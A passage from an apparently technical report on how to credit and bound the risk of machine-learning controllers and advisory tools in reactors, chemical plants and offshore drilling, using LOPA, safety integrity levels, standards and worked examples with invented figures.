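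An executive order set November 23, 2026, as the deadline for the final rule. A search in early December found no final version. In October, the NRC finished a separate rule that lets applicants use evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have already authorized. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. A developer that had tested an autonomous controller in a government demonstration reactor might be able to use the results in a commercial license application.

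### When a controller failure is tolerable

The strongest argument for tolerating an unreliable controller does not depend on probabilities. Under Part 57, an applicant could assume a maximum hypothetical accident, a severe release of radioactive material that need not be likely or even realistic. The applicant would then show that the most exposed person outside the site would receive less than 1 rem, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. If the assumed accident is worse than anything the controller could cause, the dose limit holds however often the controller fails. The NRC argues that the behavior of many small designs can be well understood without sophisticated probabilistic methods.

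Whether the assumed accident is severe enough depends on what the controller can do. A test in which the controller stops working shows that the reactor can manage without commands, but not that it can withstand the worst command, such as withdrawing every control rod at full speed. The definition of an operator-independent plant has a similar gap, since it covers whether the plant needs human action but not whether a wrong action could do harm. Harmful errors do come up in Part 57's provisions on drug testing and fatigue, and the NRC asks for comments on how to decide which errors are credible.

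Passive cooling also depends on air reaching the reactor vessel and on the core not starting out too hot. A flood might block the air inlets and damage the controller's sensors at the same time. The designer therefore has to examine that sequence separately, even if the reactor has already survived a controller failure without a flood and a blocked inlet with a working controller.

Applicants could instead analyze a maximum credible accident, which leaves out events they can show to be unrealistic. This might justify a smaller site or fewer safety-grade components for the same reactor. But if an applicant excludes an accident because the controller or a remote operator would prevent it, the applicant needs evidence that the controller or operator is reliable.

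The NRC also limits each reactor to 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, partly to provide some protection against accidents worse than those analyzed. Neither limit necessarily covers a software fault that affects several reactors at one site. If ten neighboring reactors each gave the same person a dose just under 1 rem, the total would be almost 10 rem.

An analyst can check these cases without estimating the controller's failure rate. For each sequence, the analyst simulates the most harmful controller output that the hardware allows, at the worst moment, and applies it to every reactor that shares the software. In sequences where the core stays within its limits, the controller's reliability affects only how often the plant shuts down. In the others, a mechanical stop that limits how far or how fast the rods can move may be easier to justify than a very low probability of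 software failure.

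## Modeling machine learning in chemical plants and offshore installations

Microreactor designers are still testing learned controllers on digital twins, but a synthetic rubber plant in Japan has used one to operate valves since 2022. Process engineers seldom build a full PRA for a plant like this. They usually rely on layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which considers one cause and one consequence at a time and multiplies a few order-of-magnitude estimates.

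### Layers of protection

The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, then lists the layers that could each stop the accident. Every layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. In an invented example, a level controller fails 0.1 times a year and starts to overfill a vessel. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten the operator doesn't respond correctly. A shutdown system should then close the feed valve, and fails to do so one time in 100. The vessel overfills

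0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year.

An analyst can credit a layer only if it is independent of the cause and of the other layers. Suppose a learned controller takes over level control, and the same software filters the alarms. A fault that causes an error in its level estimate may also suppress the high-level alarm. The analyst then gives the alarm no credit by setting its failure probability to 1, and the frequency becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

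LOPA has no cutsets to reveal a shared cause, so it depends on this all-or-nothing rule. The rule overstates the risk if the filter hides the alarm in only some control failures, but an analyst who overlooks a link can make a much larger error. The last row of the table assumes that the controller, alarm and shutdown system all read one level transmitter, whose faults cause 5 percent of the control failures.

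| Arrangement | Alarm and shutdown both fail, given a control failure | Overfills per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Filter hides the alarm in one control failure out of five | 0.0028 | 0.00028 |
| Filter always hides the alarm | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| All three share a transmitter | 0.051 | 0.0051 |

Vendors already offer AI for both alarm management and control-loop optimization. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026), about software for power and water plants, is tagged with both topics. A plant that used one product for both functions would have to find out whether a single fault could affect both.

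The shutdown system in the example is a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary control system. Engineers grade each of its functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 means an average PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 between 0.01 and 0.001, and SIL 3 between 0.001 and 0.0001. If the company's limit for this accident is 0.0001 per year, losing the alarm layer means the shutdown system's PFD has to fall from 0.01 to 0.001, a whole integrity level. The plant may need a second sensor and a second valve to achieve this.

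Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, an analyst can't assume that a control system built outside the standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. This limit applies even if the developer of a learned controller believes it would fail only once in 50 years. The plant still needs evidence that the controller's dangerous failure rate is no higher than the one assumed.

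Many companies draw the layers of protection as a bow-tie diagram. The loss of control, such as a gas leak, is the knot in the middle. Causes and preventive barriers are on the left, as in a fault tree. Consequences and the barriers that limit them are on the right, as in an event tree. The diagram helps an analyst spot an AI tool that is used on both sides. If one model controls the pressure and also interprets the gas detectors, a single fault could both cause a leak and prevent its detection.

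### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The controller in Japan runs part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, explains why the plant's engineers chose this column. Most of the process was already automatic, but operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Changes in the weather kept disrupting this balance, and conventional automatic control could not compensate.

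Yokogawa (2022) and the later account describe how the companies introduced the controller.

1. They built a simulator of the plant, on which a reinforcement-learning algorithm practiced. Yokogawa had developed the algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.
2. Engineers compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.
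3. For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The controller then set the two valves itself, within rule-based limits.

The existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and operators could switch the AI off and return to normal control. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. In LOPA terms, a controller failure is an initiating cause, and the AI is not credited as a protection layer.

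The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff add that the AI can operate both valves at once, which a person can't. If the original hazard study considered one wrong valve position at a time, the analyst should add the case in which the controller moves both valves to their worst positions together, and check that the shutdown system can still handle it.

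Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller then worked for almost a year, through temperature changes of about 40 degrees Celsius, and maintained the level with 40 percent less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to a manager at the company.

This record is useful to a risk analyst but short. With no failures in 35 days, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 31 a year. With no failures in four years, the limit falls to 0.75 a year, and the mean under the Jeffreys prior is 0.125 a year, close to the conventional value of 0.1. Demonstrating a rate of 0.1 a year at the same confidence level would take about 30 years without a failure, as it would for a microreactor's controller, though 30 similar columns could accumulate that operating time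 in one year.

Even four years may overstate the operating experience of any one version. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but it later reported that a new version with higher stability began operation in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Staff were also working on a further model, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2 percent of its target instead of 5 percent. Each new version weakens the case for counting earlier years. None of these accounts reports how often the controller reached its limits or set off an alarm, which would be more useful to an analyst than the absence of a takeover.

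The comparison with manual control could still favor the AI. Adjusting the valves every 15 minutes means about 35,000 rounds a year. If operators made a serious slip in one round out of 100,000, an invented figure, they would cause 0.35 disturbances a year, more than three times the conventional value for a control failure.

### From one column to a standard product

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Early results showed that the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5 percent less electricity. Acid gas often contains hydrogen sulfide, which is highly toxic, so a failure there could do more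 harm than a batch of impure butadiene. Coordinated agents can also disturb several parts of a process at once, and the analyst should treat such a disturbance as one initiating cause with a wider effect.

In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) made AI control a standard function of CENTUM, its plant control system. According to *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written news summary, the learned controller runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary control loops. If that station also generates the alarms, its failure could disable both the controls and the alarms. A shutdown system in a separate unit avoids this problem, and Yokogawa sells one that meets SIL 3.

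The new CENTUM version also estimates product quality or concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows. A plant might use that estimate for both the controller and an alarm, and an error in the estimate would then defeat both.

Other suppliers are aiming to automate the whole control room. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) concerns a product for the plastics producer Borouge International. If such a system takes over the operators' work, the analyst has to reassess every alarm response that the plant's LOPA credits to a person.

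### Drilling rigs and control rooms offshore

Even without AI, the alarm layer may fail more than 1 in 10 times when it is needed. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, audited the cabins from which drillers run a rig. Its *Report on alarm management systems in drillers cabins* describes high alarm rates at several companies and many alarms that stayed on permanently, which can keep a driller from noticing a new problem.

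Suppose a flood of alarms makes the driller miss 3 in 10 of the important ones, and a filter would reduce that to 1 in 10. If the filter hides the alarm in a share c of control failures, the alarm layer fails with probability c + 0.1(1 − c), so the filter is worth having if c is below about 22 percent. A filter from a separate supplier, with its own sensors, would be more likely to meet that condition than one built into the controller.

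SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed automation in drilling and other industries and found that it had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users, much as the Yokkaichi plant did. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems* adds that drillers may move from active work to supervision and lose some of their situation awareness. Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, found few studies of how automation changes work in the petroleum industry. The consultancy Safetec reports that developers struggle to include users' needs when they choose a data model because nobody is sure how people will work once the tool arrives. That uncertainty is also a problem for HRA analysts, who must define a task before they can estimate its HEP.

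*CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for checking how well a control room can handle abnormal situations by walking through scenarios with the people who will do the work. The method helps identify which failures to model but doesn't supply their probabilities.

Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* summarizes three scenarios that researchers at the Norwegian institute NORCE recently worked through. In one, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the drillers can't see enough to intervene in time. In another, AI regulates the pressure in the well while a supervisor loses track of why it makes its decisions. In the third, a language model makes errors in a drilling plan, and people use the plan without understanding the tool's limits. An analyst would put the language model's errors in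 the tree as latent faults and the other two scenarios as takeover failures.

The NORCE researchers propose Safe Mode Management for the handover. Instead of stopping abruptly or leaving everything to the driller, the system moves to a temporary safe state that gives the driller time to assess the situation. Suppose, for illustration, that drillers need a median of 4 minutes to take over, that their times follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.6, and that they have 6 minutes. They are too late 25 percent of the time. If the safe state extends the limit to 15 minutes, that falls to 1.4 percent. If the system fails to reach the safe state one time in ten, the total is

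0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.037,

and two thirds of the remaining failures come from those cases. The reliability of the safe mode therefore matters more here than further training would.

A safe state is also harder to define for drilling than for a small reactor that can simply shut down. Stopping the mud pumps lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, which may let gas in. The analyst should check the chosen safe state against each accident in the model.

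In the Norwegian Risk OMT project, researchers included working conditions and management in a risk model of offshore leaks caused by maintenance work. They put a Bayesian network beneath the fault tree. In this network, management affects conditions such as competence and time pressure, which in turn affect the probability of each error. An AI tool could be added to the network as another condition.

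Suppose an assistant plans maintenance jobs, and its plans are sound for 90 percent of them. With a sound plan, the technician makes an error 1 percent of the time and the checker misses it 5 percent of the time. With a poor plan, which both of them read, the figures are 10 and 50 percent. Multiplying the two averages, 0.019 and 0.095, gives a probability of 0.0018 for an undetected error. The network calculates each case separately:

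0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0055.

The correct value is three times as high because the technician and the checker rely on the same plan. The network represents this dependence well, but its probabilities usually come from expert judgment, and experts have little experience with AI planners.

### Assurance that has to be renewed

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, published *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) as a recommended practice for gathering evidence that a system with AI meets expectations. DNV says that its ordinary certificates last three to five years, but that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI system. This is true of a system that keeps learning in service. A controller with fixed parameters doesn't change from day to day, though its operating conditions may, for example when the feedstock changes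 or a sensor drifts.

DNV calls for continuous assurance, with real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated evaluation of the risks. Hafver (2025), in slides for DNV, recommends modularity where several companies share responsibility. Continuous assurance could also keep a LOPA up to date, if the plant recorded every demand on its alarms and shutdown system and compared the count with the assumed rate of 0.1 a year. Two demands in the first year would be strong evidence against that rate, since at that rate the chance of two or more is about 0.5 percent.

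### What the functional-safety standards cover

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable systems, and IEC 61511 builds on it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting software faults. It gives no recommendation on this technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The entry predates modern machine learning and covers no use of AI other than fault correction.

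The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has no specific rules for machine learning. It covers application programs written in the restricted languages that engineers use for shutdown logic, and refers developers who use general programming languages to IEC 61508. A neural network would normally fall under IEC 61508. That standard calls for developers to write down what the software must do and then check the program against it, but a developer who trains a network on examples may not have a complete specification.

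ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, is an attempt to fill the gap. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional-safety standards don't address AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Its example classification sorts AI by how close it comes to the safety function. The process-plant examples below are illustrations.

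| Usage level | Role of the AI | Process-plant example | May it learn in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automated decisions | A classifier that triggers a shutdown | No |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | Diagnosis of a sticking shutdown valve | No |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that checks shutdown logic | No |
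| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect | A learned process controller | No |
| D | Outside, and isolated so that it has no effect | A scheduling tool on a separate network | Yes |

A controller like the one in Yokkaichi fits level C, for which the report's example is AI that raises or lowers the rate of demands on the safety system. The controller does not move to level D just because the shutdown system works well without it, since a bad controller would still create more demands.

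The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I with existing standards, and Class II with additional methods. According to the report, no adequate set of methods is known for Class III. One tool can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely Class II or III. On a strict reading, the table includes no acceptable way to use Class III technology, even at level C. So even if a plant's controller is outside the safety system, the operator has to show either that its methods are adequate for Class II or that the controller can't affect the safety function at all.

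The report offers general remedies, such as a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, but warns that a human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and can even increase it. It also warns that as a model learns from more ordinary cases, it may get worse at handling the rare but real ones that safety functions exist for.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* describes as forthcoming. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a new project in May 2024, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance.

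### Behind the shutdown system or inside it

When a learned controller backed up by a conventional shutdown system fails, an alarm sounds or the process trips, so engineers can count the failures and compare them with the assumed rate. If the controller fails ten times as often as they assumed, accidents also become ten times as frequent. That may be unacceptable, but the higher failure rate is likely to show up within a year or two. If there is more than one demand a year, however, the standards no longer treat the shutdown system as a low-demand system, and engineers have to judge it by its rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of its probability of failure on demand.

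Errors in a learned component of a safety function can go unnoticed for decades. Suppose a shutdown function consists of a level sensor with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, logic with a PFD of 0.0002 and a valve with a PFD of 0.006. The total is about 0.0082, which meets the SIL 2 requirement of less than 0.01. A developer replaces the sensor with a camera whose hardware is equally reliable, plus a classifier that recognizes a high level. To keep the total below 0.01, the classifier can miss no more than 0.18 percent of real overfills. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,660 overfills without a miss. If each plant has one overfill every ten years, observing that many would take more than 16,000 plant-years. The developer would therefore have to stage or simulate nearly all of them, which risks a distribution shift between the test cases and real overfills.

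A learned component is easier to justify where no conventional sensor can do the job. If a camera and classifier could detect four out of five gas leaks that the fixed detectors can't reach, they would be worth having, even though a 20 percent miss rate is too high for SIL 1.

Where a conventional trip already exists, the safety of adding a classifier depends largely on how the two are wired together. Suppose the conventional trip fails 1 percent of the time, the classifier misses 5 percent of real demands, and their failures are independent.

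| Wiring | Probability that the shutdown fails |
|---|---|
| Conventional trip alone | 0.010 |
| Either one can trip the plant | 0.0005 |
| Both must agree before the plant trips | 0.060 |

A plant might require both the classifier and the conventional trip to signal a shutdown, so that the classifier can block false trips. But this makes the shutdown six times as likely to fail when it is needed. If either one can trip the plant, a failed classifier can't block the conventional trip, so the analyst can keep the conventional trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and take no credit for the AI. This arrangement causes more false trips, each followed by a restart with its own hazards, and the analyst should include those in the model.

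## Deciding how much risk credit a tool receives

If a chemical plant wires a classifier so that it can trigger a trip but cannot block one, the analyst can leave the shutdown system's failure probability unchanged and claim no benefit from the AI. Wiring cannot limit an advisory tool in a control room this way, because the tool affects the plant through the crew, and its advice can mislead them as well as help them. The analyst has to decide how much of the tool's expected benefit to count as risk credit, and can broadly follow one of three policies.

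- Zero credit: the PRA claims no benefit from the tool.
- Conservative credit: the PRA claims only the benefit that the evidence supports at its pessimistic end.
- Full credit: the PRA claims the best estimate of the benefit.

### The case for each policy

If a tool receives zero credit, the plant's safety case does not depend on its help. The vendor can retrain the tool, or the plant can switch it off, without removing a credited benefit from the safety case. Zero credit also fits the current evidence, since nobody appears to have measured error rates for nuclear operators who use a language-model adviser.

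Many analysts would apply zero credit by leaving the tool out of the model, but as with the expert systems of the 1980s, that is cautious only if the tool does no harm. In the notation of the 2008 tree, a crew that gains nothing from right advice but sometimes follows wrong advice has

HEP = b_w + b_c f_w (1 − q).

This is higher than the unaided HEP, b_w, unless the tool is never wrong or the crew never follows wrong advice. A zero-credit analysis therefore needs an upper limit on how often the tool misleads the crew. It also needs evidence that operators' own diagnoses are still as good as they were before the tool was introduced.

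Conservative credit gives developers and plant owners a reason to gather evidence, because every good test raises the lower limit on the benefit. The analyst needs tests of the tool on the accident in question, plus experiments in which crews receive both right and wrong advice. But caution in one part of a PRA can distort the whole. If the model overstates the risk of the sequence that the tool improves, the plant may spend money on it and neglect a sequence that is now more dangerous.

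That distortion is also the main argument for full credit. A PRA is supposed to be realistic, and US guidance calls for comparing mean values with its limits. But a best estimate requires the most evidence, including data from crews like the plant's own and reason to expect the numbers to stay valid after the next software update.

A tool can provide a real benefit that analysts still can't quantify. The slides published with Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, include a case from the supplier Curtiss-Wright. Its monitoring software detected that a bearing's oil temperature had risen by about 20 degrees Fahrenheit. The control system showed the oil pump running, but the pump had tripped without an alarm, and staff started the other one. The detection was useful, but an analyst can't determine from a list of detections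 how many failures the software missed.

### Working out the credit for one advisory tool

The numbers in this example are invented. After a certain disturbance, which happens 0.01 times a year, a tool shows the crew its diagnosis on a control room screen. Unaided crews misdiagnose the disturbance 5 percent of the time, and the automatic backup then fails 2 percent of the time. Without the tool, the disturbance, misdiagnosis and backup failure occur together 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 times a year, or 10 times in a million years.

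The analyst first traces the tool's output and inputs. The output goes only to the screen, so the tool affects the risk model through the human error probability (HEP). The tool shares most of its sensors with the crew's displays, but the crew also has one gauge that the tool doesn't use.

The next step is to model the harm. A crew that acts on wrong advice may turn off working equipment, so the backup fails 6 percent of the time in those cases. The change in the sequence frequency is

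0.01 × [0.06 × b_c f_w (1 − q) − 0.02 × b_w f_c r].

The part with 0.06 is the harm from wrong advice, and the part with 0.02 is the benefit from right advice.

Suppose the developer has run 299 independent tests on this accident without an error, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on f_w at 1 percent and the mean at 0.17 percent. As in the earlier simulator example, 4 of 20 crews followed wrong advice, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 44 percent. Researchers also staged a misleading start to the accident until 20 crews had made the wrong diagnosis. Of these crews, 12 accepted correct advice, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 81 percent.

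| Treatment in the PRA | Tool wrong | Crew follows wrong advice | Mistaken crew accepts right advice | Sequence frequency, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool left out | – | – | – | 10.0 |
| Zero credit, harm included | 1% | 44% | 0% | 12.5 |
| Conservative credit | 1% | 44% | 36% | 8.9 |
| Full credit | 0.17% | 20% | 60% | 4.2 |

Leaving the tool out gives a lower frequency than giving it zero credit and including its harm, so leaving it out is the less cautious choice. The conservative row is more pessimistic than a single 95 percent limit because it assumes all three inputs are at the bad end of their ranges at once.

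The analyst then varies the tool's error rate, which is the input most likely to be wrong in a rare accident. The columns use the same crew responses as the previous table.

| Tool wrong | Zero credit | Conservative credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.4% | 11.0 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 12.5 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 2% | 15.0 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 22.5 | 19.1 | 10.0 |

The tool neither raises nor lowers risk if it is wrong 5 percent of the time with the best-estimate crew responses, or 1.4 percent of the time with the pessimistic ones. An analyst who is confident that the error rate is below 1 percent can say that the tool lowers the risk, although the size of the reduction remains very uncertain.

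The analyst then compares these results with a decision threshold. The example uses 1 in a million per year, the level below which US guidance on license changes treats an increase as very small. The guidance also allows for increases of up to 10 in a million if the plant's total core damage frequency is below 100 in a million. Under zero credit, the example's increase is 2.5 in a million. For the increase to fall below 1 in a million, the tool has to be wrong less than 0.4 percent of the time. Showing this would take about 750 tests without an error. Under conservative credit, the same threshold allows an error rate of 1.8 percent, and about 165 error-free tests would be enough to show it.

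An owner who claims no benefit may need a better tool than one who claims a modest benefit, because there is no claimed benefit to offset the harm. The owner can run more tests on the tool or more experiments with crews. Another independent gauge might also make wrong advice easier to recognize.

The result is also sensitive to the crew's own skill. If operators check their instruments less carefully and their own error rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, the conservative estimate rises from 8.9 to 10.2 in a million, and the tool no longer reduces the risk. A plant would have to observe more than 3,000 unaided diagnoses to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, so regular practice without the tool is a more realistic safeguard than counting errors.

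### Operating limits and withdrawal

Suppose 5 percent of these disturbances begin at reduced power, where nobody has tested the tool. If the tool stays on and is wrong every time at reduced power, the conservative estimate for the sequence rises to 21.5 in a million per year. If the plant switches it off at reduced power, the estimate is 9.3 in a million per year, even if crews that have come to rely on the tool misdiagnose 8 percent of the accidents they face without it. In this example, the operating limit lowers the estimate more than any likely improvement in the tool's accuracy within the tested range would.

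The credit should lapse when the conditions it was based on change. A retrained model, a replaced sensor or a revised emergency procedure should each require a new review. The plant can also monitor the tool's error rate, for example by running it on 100 new simulated disturbances every quarter and withdrawing the credit after four or more errors. In any given quarter, a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time would have about a 2 percent chance of losing its credit under this rule, compared with 74 percent for a tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time.

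When the analyst withdraws the credit, the modeled risk can be higher than before the plant bought the tool, because the crew has come to rely on it. With a reliant crew's error rate of 8 percent, the sequence frequency without the tool is 16 in a million per year, compared with 10 in a million before the purchase. To judge how urgent this is, the analyst can use methods for equipment that is temporarily out of service. The *CRM Tutorial* (2026) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-supported research organization, gives example risk thresholds, including a "yellow" warning at the level of risk that would add a core damage probability of 1 in a million in seven days.

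That corresponds to an increase of about 52 in a million per year. Losing the tool raises the conservative estimate of 8.9 in a million per year by only about 7, so the tool would have to be out for 51 days to add the same probability. The plant would have several weeks to retrain its crews or repair the tool, provided no other important equipment was out of service.

### The mock submission to the NRC

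In the example, the tool's required accuracy follows from the change in core damage frequency. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories reached the same principle in an exercise for the NRC but deferred applying it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne prepared a mock application for an AI safety system and Sandia developed a framework for evaluating it.

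The AI monitored the sodium purification system at METL, an Argonne test facility for reactors cooled by liquid sodium. The system's cold trap removes impurities by cooling the sodium until they come out of solution. The developers used training data to calibrate the AI's physics model of the system. During operation, the AI compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and treats a difference between them as a symptom. A probabilistic reasoning program combines the symptoms with prior probabilities and ranks the likely faults, including sensor faults.

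Reviewers first used "qualitative acceptance criteria" to decide whether the safety analysis report was ready for review, then evaluated the safety of the whole system. The criteria come from a scale in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025). The scale has four levels, from "not addressed" to "comprehensive", in each of five areas.

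| Area | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Tested on the specific task, medium confidence |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Significant consideration, with results given to users |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a useful mental model |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Quantified vulnerability and broad guardrails |
| Usability | None | Intuitive and well targeted |

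The scale measures how much is known about a tool, so a tool can score highly for performance without performing well. A diagnostic aid that is wrong 10 percent of the time could score highly if its developers had measured that rate thoroughly. Level 3 in performance requires a systematic test of the AI on its own task, which can supply f_w. Only level 4 requires developers to measure how well people do their job with the AI. An analyst who wants conservative or full credit for an advisory tool needs that measurement, in enough detail to separate the crew's response to right advice from its response to wrong advice.

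In their requests for more information, the reviewers asked how Argonne had divided the data for training, tuning and testing, and how it had verified the physics-based components. They also asked how accuracy varied with each input and what would happen if operators removed a faulty sensor. But seven of the twelve themes that Vilim and colleagues list concern deployment and operation. These seven include the performance required before deployment, the detection threshold, when to recalibrate, and how the tool would fit with existing maintenance procedures.

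The choice of prior probabilities can determine whether the tool raises an alarm. Suppose a set of symptoms is 50 times as likely with a blocked cold trap as with a healthy one. If the prior probability of a blockage is 1 percent, the symptoms raise it to 34 percent. If the prior is 0.1 percent, they raise it only to about 5 percent. With an alarm threshold of 30 percent, the tool would report the blockage in the first case and miss it in the second. If the priors come from the plant's PRA and a failure rate there is too low, the tool would also be more likely to miss the failures that could correct that rate.

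Vilim and colleagues conclude that developers should consider deployment carefully during research, and that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. They list setting accuracy requirements based on the effect on system safety as future work. For the purification monitor, someone would have to work out how an undetected blockage affects the reactor, how quickly, and whether another alarm would reveal it. Without those answers, a reviewer can judge whether Argonne measured the accuracy properly but not whether it is high enough.

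The laboratories expected to publish their report in early 2026. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows them presenting a draft on March 12. A search in early December found no final version.

### What regulators have asked for

The NRC reports that its October 2024 assessment examined whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. It found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas that might need clarification. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) reports potential gaps in 71 guides. The gaps fall into eight categories, including "implied manual actions" and periodic testing and monitoring, where a plant might want to replace a test with a learned monitor.

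The assessment recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. Guidance on testing for rare events would come closest to helping an analyst set f_w. An NRC working group then considered nine options for providing guidance and ranked new rulemaking, reliance on industry standards, and no change among the least desirable. Dennis observes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

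In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts also published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles for the safe and secure use of AI. Such principles can help a developer plan what evidence to gather, but they don't specify which HEP an analyst should use.

The 2026 report on RegLab, the Nuclear Energy Agency's trial of an AI anomaly detector, discusses the evidence in more detail. Regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States supported the project. According to the agency, participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. They also wanted quantifiable and auditable justification, representative data and defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection.

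The participants recommended working groups on topics such as verification, the practical limits of AI and managing remaining risk. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* adds safety envelopes and standards for uncertainty to the list. Analysts could base conservative credit on an agreed standard for uncertainty, because they would then know how pessimistic a limit to use.

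Håkansson and Blackett (2025) recommend common guidelines and safety requirements in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a broader literature review commissioned by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. They report that 67 percent of the applications in one earlier survey used simulated data, which makes it harder to support a failure probability for a real plant. Their section on HRA covers AI that helps analysts study human error, but not how an adviser would change an operator's HEP. The authority saw no need for specific further measures in the short term but intends to follow developments.

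The main findings of these documents don't include a numerical PRA credit. They cover general assurance, the wider body of evidence that a system is fit for use. An analyst needs that evidence too, but two tools that satisfy the principles could deserve very different credit, for example if one helps with a task that crews already do almost perfectly.

### Monitors around the AI

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, comes closer to a risk model. Adelard argues that AI's unspecified behavior and opaque reasoning make hazard analysis very difficult, and that testing has limits. It recommends analyzing the whole "AI-modulated system", including its people, before the AI component. The approach suits systems whose other parts can accommodate the AI's uncertain reliability.

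Adelard treats automated and human supervision as separate measures against AI failure. Its example architecture places a monitor around the AI and provides recovery paths for faults and failures. The monitor has to limit the AI enough to keep the system safe without making the AI useless. Human supervisors may have to recognize from symptoms the ways an AI can go wrong, which Adelard calls "AI pathologies". The PRA should model the monitor and the human supervisor as separate events, because the monitor may catch an impossible reading that a busy supervisor would miss, and the supervisor may notice something the monitor can't measure.

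A monitor could lower the conservative risk estimate for the invented advisory tool. If the tool is wrong 2 percent of the time, that estimate is 11.5 in a million per year, which is higher than without the tool. If a monitor blocks 80 percent of the wrong advice and mistakenly blocks 10 percent of the right advice, the estimate falls to 7.8 in a million per year, provided that crews without advice perform as well as they did before the plant had the tool.

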